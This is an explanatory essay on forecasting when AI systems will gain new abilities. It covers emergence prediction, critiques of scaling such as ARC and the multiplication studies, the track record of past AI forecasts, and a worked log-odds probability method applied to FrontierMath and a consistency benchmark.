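If every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no rising curve to extend. Snell and colleagues created one by giving weak models extra training on the task, known as *fine-tuning*. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than they otherwise would have, and more fine-tuning examples raised this threshold further. The researchers measured the threshold for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The extended curve predicted the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would start to succeed.

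The method was tested on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, including MMLU and a set of school math problems. Its best estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four, and often much closer. In some cases it worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computing needed for the ability to appear.

An error of 0.1 in the loss is substantial, because lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 2.7 times as much computing by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. The method also needs a test with hundreds of suitable training examples, which may not exist for the abilities people most want to predict. The researchers already knew that the abilities would appear, so the results are weak evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

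In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) addressed false alarms directly, though only in very small models. Howe tried to predict when an induction head would form in a particular training run. A head that attends to the previous token forms first and can serve as a warning. In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the steps before induction appeared. A warning based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead.

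Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step prediction window, which was right for all 15 of the other runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the window was also right in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. These tests produced no false alarms, even in runs where Howe had made it impossible for induction to develop.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. The warning appeared in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring a second sign, a small early improvement in copying, removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, also more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. A rule that scaled the gap to the length of the run worked better. Researchers know what to look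 for before induction appears, but they don't know the warning signs for most abilities, let alone one as complex as proving a new theorem.

#### Dates

Predicting a calendar date with any of these methods also requires a forecast of how quickly companies will lower the loss, through more computing or more efficient training. If the two together were equivalent to four times as much computing every year, Snell's best results would give about a year's warning, and an error of 0.1 in the loss would move the date by around nine months. A new training method could bring the date forward further, as happened in mathematics. Even if the forecast of the loss were perfect, the ability could appear in the first sufficiently large model or a later one by chance.

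## How good are the arguments that scaling cannot yield new kinds of ability?

When critics of AI have said the field would not reach some ability, they have often been right only about the methods of their day. Their better arguments identify an obstacle that researchers can test for, while the weaker ones would apply equally well to a project that was about to succeed.

### Something the machine lacks

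The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument of this kind in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to lists of facts. Dreyfus argued that people, by contrast, mostly sense which parts of a situation matter before they reason about it, because they have bodies, needs and years of practice at living in the world. He concluded that adding more rules and facts would never produce intelligence.

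Dreyfus's report was a very good criticism of 1960s AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected to side with the researchers who had dismissed Dreyfus, but found the report largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Neural networks also run on digital computers, but nobody writes their rules, so his criticism of those methods doesn't directly apply to them.

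Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed a similar doubt more carefully in 1961. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Neural networks are organised much like that, although they can run as software on ordinary computers. Because Shannon had described what was missing, others could look for a way to supply it.

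Critics often infer what a machine would need for a task from what people use to do it, as Hofstadter did for chess, Pierce for speech and Bar-Hillel for translation. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an unusually testable example. He said that a language model, however large, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year and a half, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. But answering these questions is much easier than physically clearing a table, and the models' success doesn't refute LeCun's broader point that text is a poor way to learn physical skills.

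### The tree and the moon

Dreyfus also objected to treating early successes as progress towards intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus similarly called deep learning a better ladder that would not necessarily get anyone to the moon.

The argument is strongest when it gives a reason why the next step is different in kind. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls the mistake of expecting early success to continue the "first-step fallacy" and gives the combinatorial explosion as the reason it doesn't. A program that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices has 1,024 to examine with ten choices and about 10¹⁵ with 50, so its success with ten is almost no evidence that it will succeed with 50.

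Without such a reason, anyone who makes the comparison is assuming its conclusion. A sceptic could have called the German V-2 rocket a tree, but it was a first step towards rockets that crossed oceans. A forecaster can't use the comparison to tell whether a new system is a dead end or an early step like the V-2. For that, the forecaster needs evidence about how performance changes as the task gets harder.

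Marcus's ladder argument has a mixed record. Speech and image recognition, deep learning's main successes in 2012, led to translation, protein structure prediction and new mathematics. But these advances came through new network designs and training methods, so Marcus could reply that engineers kept replacing the original approach.

### Shrinking gains

A language model's loss falls so slowly with size that each improvement costs much more than the last, and at some point nobody will pay for the next one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the best example. It was the company's largest model, it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much per word as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months.

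Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss leaves out whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports some of the figures, with a capability index that summarises how able each model is:

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
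| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained ten points over GPT-4o by predicting text better. The first reasoning model, o1, gained more than 15 without predicting text any better. A forecaster in 2024 would have been right to say that larger models were becoming poor value for money, but wrong to conclude that abilities would level off.

Whether gains are shrinking also depends on the scale used to measure them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about "hitting the wall" need a measure on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that AI has no such measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closest to one by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. They use much the same curve as Elo ratings, treating each test as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty.

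To find out how much computing power alone contributes, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation were built in the same way. On average, ten times as much training computation added about 0.39 units of capability. By their rough conversion to METR's time horizons, that means tasks about four times as long. The same gain is therefore a constant step on the capability scale and a fourfold increase in task length. On either scale, ten times the computation yields less than ten times the result, but quadrupling task length may be enough to cross a use threshold.

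The scale also gives a rough measure of how much the new training method added. The estimate for o3 is 0.74 units above GPT-4o's. Achieving that gain through scaling alone would have taken about 80 times the computation, though the figure ranges from 40 to almost 500 times depending on which generation of Llama the calculation uses.

### Multiplication and recombination

The common claim that language models only recombine their training data needs to be more specific, because most human writing also recombines familiar material. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more specific version, in which models solve a multi-step problem by matching parts of it to similar parts in their training data, without learning the general procedure. If so, models should do well on problems like those they have seen and fail on larger ones that the same procedure would solve.

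Multiplication is a good test because anyone who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can multiply five-digit ones by the same rules. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit problems right and almost none of the largest ones. Three-digit multiplication takes nine single-digit products, and five-digit multiplication takes 25. If GPT-4's only errors were independent slips in these products, a score of 59% would mean it got each product right 94% of the time, and it should have solved 23% of the five-digit problems. The steeper drop suggests that it lacked the procedure, although the additions also get harder.

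They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but still failed on larger ones. Neither showing it worked solutions nor a much longer training run, which cost $50,000, helped with the larger problems. But the models often got the first and last digits of an answer right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a simple pattern.

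Dziri and colleagues concluded that producing an answer one word at a time was a fundamental obstacle, and that telling a model to work step by step could not remove it. Later results support the first claim for quick answers, but not the second. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14% of its multiplication problems right with minimal reasoning and 98% with maximal reasoning. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every problem right, including that one.

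Some commercial models may use a calculator without disclosing it, which complicates the evidence. Reasoning at length also didn't guarantee success. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) found that o1 solved every five-digit problem, while DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, got only four right in three rounds of tests.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, separated the effect of a network's size from the effect of its training method. They trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers without showing any working. It got under 1% of answers right, as did a 12-layer network. The two-layer network learned the outer digits of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many digits of both numbers. They then trained the two-layer network with the working included and gradually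 removed it until the network had to do the steps internally. With this method, it got 100% right.

Size can still help, however. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% with ordinary training. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examines the Qwen2.5 family of models and finds that the small ones do best on sums that appear often in text. The larger ones make mistakes more like a person's, mostly where there is a lot to carry, so they seem to be learning something closer to the procedure. The paper also finds that strong models still fail at some trivial tasks.

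### Running out of data or power

Limits on resources apply to any form of scaling. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they changed the estimate to between 2026 and 2032, partly because filtered web pages had proved more useful than expected. Reinforcement learning gave developers another source of training data, though it helps much less with essays or business decisions, which no program can reliably grade.

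A shortage of electricity or chips would mainly slow progress rather than stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 with no growth in computing power. At the lower rate, a gain that now takes two years would take nearly four. Their range for the algorithms' contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the same gain could take anywhere from just over two years to 11.

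### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test to separate reasoning from memory. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. The test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve simple ideas such as symmetry, counting and objects that move. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles should help little.

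Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and adapt stored patterns, and that making them larger would not teach them to solve truly new problems. Scores on his ARC benchmark supported this view for five years.

| Date | System | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3, within a cost limit | 1 | 76% |
| December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the computing | 1 | 88% |
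| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Spring 2025 | o3, as released | 2 | 3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 85% |
| March 2026 | leading models at the test's launch | 3 | under 1% |

Both sides could cite the December 2024 result as evidence. Chollet wrote that more computing power would not have got GPT-4 to that result. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without long reasoning, later scored only 10%, which supports his claim. The puzzles had required a new method, as he had said they would.

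Believers in scaling could answer that many critics had demanded a break with language models, and the new method was hardly that. OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning to a language model, without programming in rules about shapes. The score also rose with computing power, although using 172 times as much only about doubled the odds of a right answer. Chollet suspected that o3 was searching through many possible lines of reasoning, whereas OpenAI's staff described it as a language model with more reinforcement learning. The sceptics were right only if "language model" means a model that answers straight away, which would exclude o3.

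In June 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles. GPT-4o could therefore already propose good rules, even though it scored 5% when asked directly.

Chollet's test has been excellent at finding abilities that current models lack, but low first scores have been a poor guide to how long they would lack them. The best result on the second version rose from about 3% to 85% in less than a year. The third version uses small video games that come without instructions. Its percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones because its scoring penalises a system for taking more moves than people do.

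### The method and the field

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not compute certain functions. The easiest example is "exactly one of these two inputs is on". A network without a middle layer multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Because t is at least 0, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the network wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

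More training cannot overcome the limit this proof establishes, but adding a middle layer can. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. A practical way to train networks with middle layers became widely known only in 1986, partly because few people were being paid to look for one.

AI today is in the opposite position, because enormous sums go to people looking for new methods. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that the current method will not reach some ability within ten years. If it fails, and there is a 60% chance that a replacement will reach the ability in that time, the field's overall chance of success is still 64%. To rule out the ability, the critic must also be confident that any replacement will fail, and most impossibility arguments leave this out.

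#### Sutton and Kaplan

People often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, as the case for scaling. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

But in several of these examples, researchers had to find a new method before more computing power helped. Sutton recommended methods that keep improving with more computation, but that doesn't imply that any particular one will be enough. In 2025 he said he doubted that language models were such a method, because they learn from what people have written instead of from the results of their own actions.

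In December 2026 Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another lead author of that paper, supported this by reporting that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. If they are right, those Claude models took less than five times as much computation to train as GPT-4, released three years earlier.

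Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that this progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given capability about sixfold every year. Their range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because estimates of how much added computing power improves capability differ across the three generations of Llama. On their central figures, algorithms account for a little over half of the yearly gain, which is consistent with Kaplan's account but doesn't strongly confirm it.

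A forecast that extended the capability trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out, so reasoning probably wasn't the only cause. The trend still predicted progress much better than the shrinking gains from size alone did.

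None of this makes computing power unimportant. Researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

By this formula, quadrupling computing power with the same staff almost doubles the pace of software progress. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, though much of that goes on serving customers.

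Some methods also work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of the computation in a small training run and 75% in a run 100,000 times as large. The larger saving requires both the method and the scale, so hardly any company does what "scaling alone" describes.

### The doubters of 2026

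The most careful current doubts are about open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between these and tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the test with better models.

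Reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark the answers, so there is good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at work that is hard to mark. Most tests of AI also favour tasks that a program can mark, so a steep trend in test scores may not carry over to other work. But the gap need not be permanent. No program can reliably mark a translation, yet machines caught up with commissioned translators on ordinary text. They had an enormous supply of human examples to learn from, though, and open-ended research has far fewer.

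LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, largely from video. He thinks language models are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence. His objection is to that method, and his company depends on the field finding another. Language models' progress in mathematics and programming counts against the stronger versions of his view. The best evidence for it would be a world model learning physical tasks that language-based systems could not.

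Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. He sees support for this view in the fact that leading systems now write and run code. He has a point, and proofs that Lean can check are another example. But the neural network usually writes the symbolic part itself, whereas many advocates of symbols once had hand-built knowledge in mind. And such hybrids were already in use when Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast about AI mathematics.

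### Questions to put to an impossibility claim

1. *What exactly does the claim rule out?* "Understanding" is too vague to forecast. "Multiplying two nine-digit numbers correctly nine times out of ten" is specific enough, and so is "getting a research paper past expert reviewers".

2. *Which method does it cover?* A critic of language models should say whether the term includes reinforcement learning, long reasoning, running code and the use of many agents. The argument over o3 would have been much shorter if both sides had settled this in 2023.

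3. *What is the mechanism?* Minsky and Papert had a proof, and Bai and colleagues could point to the digits that a network failed to learn. A known mechanism also tells engineers what to change, so a very precise argument against a method may be an early sign of its replacement.

4. *What result would refute it, and by when?* Aaronson complains of people who promise to reconsider their view of AI when it does some dramatic thing, and afterwards deny that they ever doubted it would. Aaronson, who admits to having been wrong about AI, asks whether the news of 2026 would have looked like the start of a takeoff to someone reading it in 2006. A written test makes it harder to forget what one expected. LeCun's example of the table failed quickly, but it taught forecasters more than a claim that no result could have contradicted.

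## How should a forecaster put a number on a crossing?

AI forecasters have done best when they could extend a measured trend towards a well-defined target, and worse when they relied on a general sense of how hard a task is. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast progress would be, though some overestimated it.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones came before their median date, and six came later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. No machine had beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been confident that one would by then.

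Grace asked a mostly different group of researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all of them before the new median dates and eight of them outside the 90% range. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

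Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked. If people always say that a fairly hard task is about six years away, their forecasts will look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next. The typical predicted date slipped by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

The 2016 forecasts also looked more accurate in 2023 than they do now, because nobody could yet score the most distant ones. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, about forty years too late.

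Individual forecasters can learn more from their mistakes if they write down probabilities. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored eleven predictions about AI with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22. Seven of the eleven predictions came true, a little under the 7.75 that the stated probabilities implied.

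Three of the successes were forecasts of scores on Atari video games, which Brundage made by extending existing trends on a graph. In all four failures, he expected faster progress than occurred. For example, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of 2017 and a 70% chance that a program would far exceed human scores at Montezuma's Revenge, an unusually difficult Atari game. Brundage blamed such misses on trusting a few optimistic experts and on a vague sense that a subfield was "hot". Forecasters on Metaculus also expected success at Montezuma's Revenge too soon.

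Even the successful Atari forecasts depended on their wording. Brundage had predicted a median score of 300–500% of a human tester's, and Ape-X reached 434%. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best result with resources similar to those of the earlier systems was 223%. The forecast was right about the best score, but it would have misled a reader who took it as a forecast of better methods.

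The largest current record comes from LEAP, a three-year survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It covers AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people who have been outstanding at predicting world events. Todd, a member of the panel, compared the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. The table also includes the experts' figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, from the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

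| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

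Four misses in the same direction may all come from one mistake, in which case they are weaker evidence of bias than four independent misses would be. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Anyone who assumed a return to the old pace would have forecast too low on every related question.

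Some forecasts in Todd's review predicted progress that was too fast. Events have unfolded at 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Yet *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. So a forecaster who now doubles every estimate to make up for past caution would probably overshoot on questions about the wider economy.

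### From a trend to a probability

Before estimating a probability, a forecaster has to fix the threshold, the date and the evidence that will settle the question, and should also state how much money, time and outside help the system may use. Small changes of wording can change the answer a great deal. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 2061, while those asked about every occupation gave a median of 2138.

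Next, the forecaster chooses a metric as close as possible to the threshold. For an overtaking threshold, this is usually a direct comparison with the rival. For a use threshold, it should measure how often the system does the whole job properly under the conditions in which people would use it. If only exam scores are available, the forecaster must also estimate how they relate to performance on the job, and include the uncertainty in that estimate in the final forecast.

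Many metrics are percentages, which cannot keep rising in a straight line. It is better to convert them to *log-odds* before extending the trend:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% about 2, 98% about 3.9 and 99% about 4.6. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7. The Elo formula has the same form, so a chess program whose rating rises steadily also gains log-odds steadily against a fixed rival. To turn a projected log-odds value L back into a percentage, the forecaster uses p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

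A straight line in log-odds is still an assumption. If a few questions are much harder than the rest, scores near the top will rise more slowly than the line predicts. If the answer key has errors, no system can reach 100%, and the formula needs the true maximum in place of 1. Very low scores are also an unreliable starting point, because a couple of lucky answers may raise a score from 1% to 2%, a difference of 0.7 units of log-odds.

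Next, the forecaster estimates the chance that each gate will be open by the date in question. Multiplying these chances is correct only if the gates are independent. A driverless taxi service might need both safe driving on freeways and a regulator's permission. The first makes the second much more likely, so multiplying the two separate estimates would give too low a number.

The trend itself may also change. Sharp changes of pace were common in AI Impacts' historical trends, so a forecast several years ahead should include some chance of a stall and some chance that a new method speeds up progress. Impossibility claims matter mostly when estimating these chances. If a claim identifies a flaw in a particular method, it lowers the estimate only for scenarios that rely on that method. Claims too vague to test should hardly change the estimate for any scenario.

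The forecaster finally gives each scenario a weight w and estimates the chance p of a crossing within it. The overall probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Writing down the weights lets other people see which ones they disagree with, and lets the forecaster work out in advance how much a piece of news should matter. The weights are still judgements, and writing them down does not make them accurate.

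### Working backwards: FrontierMath

In December 2025, a forecaster predicting the best FrontierMath score for September 2026 had two scores to work from, about 2% in November 2024 and 40% thirteen months later. In percentage points, the score had risen by 2.9 a month, and nine more months at that pace would take it to 66%. In log-odds, it had risen by 0.27 a month, from −3.89 to −0.41, and nine more months at that pace would take it to 2.01, or 88%.

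The actual score was 94%. The log-odds line reaches that level about three months late and the straight line more than nine months late, so the conversion seems to help a lot.

But the scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the researchers used different code for the first results in 2024, and in November 2025 they gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem. A bigger change followed on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all problems. Of the 300 in the main set, Epoch corrected 123 and removed five.

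If each error made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the old main set. Two other results suggest a similar limit. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the later record on the old version as 50%. The forecast of 88% was therefore probably unreachable on the test the forecaster was looking at. It came close to the September score partly because Epoch repaired the questions.

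A rough correction is to divide the old scores by 0.57. The 2% becomes 3.5%, and the 40% becomes 70%. The second figure can be checked, because Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 67% for that model, released in December 2025, apparently on the corrected main set. Redoing the forecast from 3.5% and 67% gives a different picture:

| Starting scores | Straight line | Log-odds line | Observed, September 2026 |
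|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 40%, as published | 66% | 88% | 94% |
| 1% and 40% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| 3.5% and 67%, corrected | 111% | 97% | 94% |

With the corrected scores, the straight line gives an impossible answer and the log-odds line is slightly too high. Its forecast is too high by about a factor of two in the odds, whereas the published scores had made it look too low by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds a point in between, 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, when the corrected line would have predicted 93%. Log-odds is clearly the better scale here, but the data can't show whether progress in log-odds was speeding up or slowing down.

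One example chosen after the event proves little, and the Switchboard test of speech recognition gives the opposite result. A log-odds line through the error rates for 1995 and 2000 predicts a rate of 0.8% in 2015, but after the long plateau the actual rate was 8%.

Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have been enough to predict when AI would solve open problems. On 1 September 2026, Epoch launched a test of 68 significant Erdős problems, none of which had a known solution in August, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, according to MindStudio, and the other models tested solved practically none. In log-odds, 3% is 6.2 units below the 94% on FrontierMath. At the pace of 0.27 units a month, that gap looks like almost two years of progress.

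Yet OpenAI's results on hundreds of other open problems came within weeks. To foresee them, a forecaster in 2025 would have needed information missing from the exam scores: how much harder open problems were than exam problems, how many open problems a company would attempt, and how their difficulty varied.

### Working forwards: Humanity's First Exam

AI systems have not yet clearly crossed the threshold of reliability on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants, which might rename the people or move the objects in the picture.

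Every model answered every question six times without tools. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the researchers estimated its chance of being right on four tries in a row as

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the right answers. Six right answers give 100%, five give 33%, four give 7%, and three or fewer give zero. A family's consistency score is the product of the figures for its four questions, so it estimates the chance that all 16 answers are right.

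The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their consistency averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Four people each tried the original question of every family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, even though the researchers had already dropped the questions that more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody measured the people's consistency.

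#### The target

Suppose the question is whether a publicly available model will reach 99% consistency on the full set of 136 families by the end of 2027, under the same conditions as in the November 2026 results. Reaching that level on this test would not show that a model is reliable enough for any particular job. A hospital or an insurer would need a test of the same design built from its own documents and pictures. But the target is precise and shows what near-perfect reliability requires.

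A 99% threshold is much stricter than it sounds. To reach it, a model can lose no more than the equivalent of 1.36 full family scores out of 136. One wrong answer among a family's 24 reduces that family's score by two thirds. Out of 3,264 answers, a model could get one wrong in each of two families, or fail one family completely and make no other mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 72 answers wrong.

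#### The trend

The best pair of results for estimating a trend comes from two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% about two months later. In log-odds, the score rose from 1.61 to 2.50, or 0.44 a month. The 99% target is 4.60 in log-odds, and a straight line through the two results reaches it a little under five months after the second, in April 2027.

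There are good reasons to distrust that date. The newer score has a 95% margin of error of 4.3 percentage points either way, which alone could put the date anywhere between the turn of the year and the end of 2027. The choice of questions probably also makes the trend too steep. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a few models available in mid-2026 had got it wrong. Close successors of those models may share their weaknesses, while later models differ more from them and so look better on this set. For the same reason, testing much older models would not give a fair longer trend.

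For comparison, the best FrontierMath score rose by 0.23 a month between December 2025 and September 2026, with both scores measured on the corrected problems. At that pace, a model would reach 99% consistency around the end of August 2027.

#### The gates

Vision is the main obstacle. The researchers classified 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Letting models reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from little reasoning to a lot, its score rose from 55% to 97.5% on the mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 67% to 70% on the vision families.

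More attempts would not help the leading model much either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, and 97.9% correctly on at least one. Almost all its mistakes were on questions it got wrong all four times.

The difficulty extends beyond pictures. No model scored above 88.9% on the 18 families about reasoning and language. That is equivalent to failing two of them, which is enough to rule out an overall score of 99%.

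Errors in the test could be another gate, as they were for FrontierMath. A second AI model reviewed the wrong answers and judged that 3% of them might be correct or defensible. That is as many answers as the 18 models gave to one or two questions. One faulty question lowers the maximum score to 99.3%, and two in different families lower it to 98.5%, below the target. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The researchers had checked it and found nothing wrong, but a later audit should start with questions like this.

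#### The estimate

The weights below are illustrative. I assume that the test has at most one faulty family, or that its makers correct the faults in time.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of 99% by end of June 2027 | Chance of 99% by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent OpenAI pace continues | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Progress slows to the FrontierMath pace | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Scores stall on the hardest pictures | 20% | 0% | 5% |
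| A new method greatly improves vision | 10% | 40% | 85% |
| Weighted total | | 21% | 55% |

Given a 70% chance that the questions are sound enough, the final probability of success is about 15% by the end of June 2027 and 39% by the end of the year. Someone who looked only at the headline numbers, 98% on one try and a target of 99%, might have guessed that success was nearly certain within a few months.

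The forecast depends more on the assumption about faulty questions than on the choice of trend. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the fastest scenario to the stall lowers the year-end figure from 39% to 27%. Raising the assumed chance that the test is sound from 70% to 95% raises the figure from 39% to 52%, and cutting that chance to 40% lowers the figure to 22%. A forecaster with an hour to spare might therefore improve the forecast more by checking the published fifth of the questions than by fitting curves.

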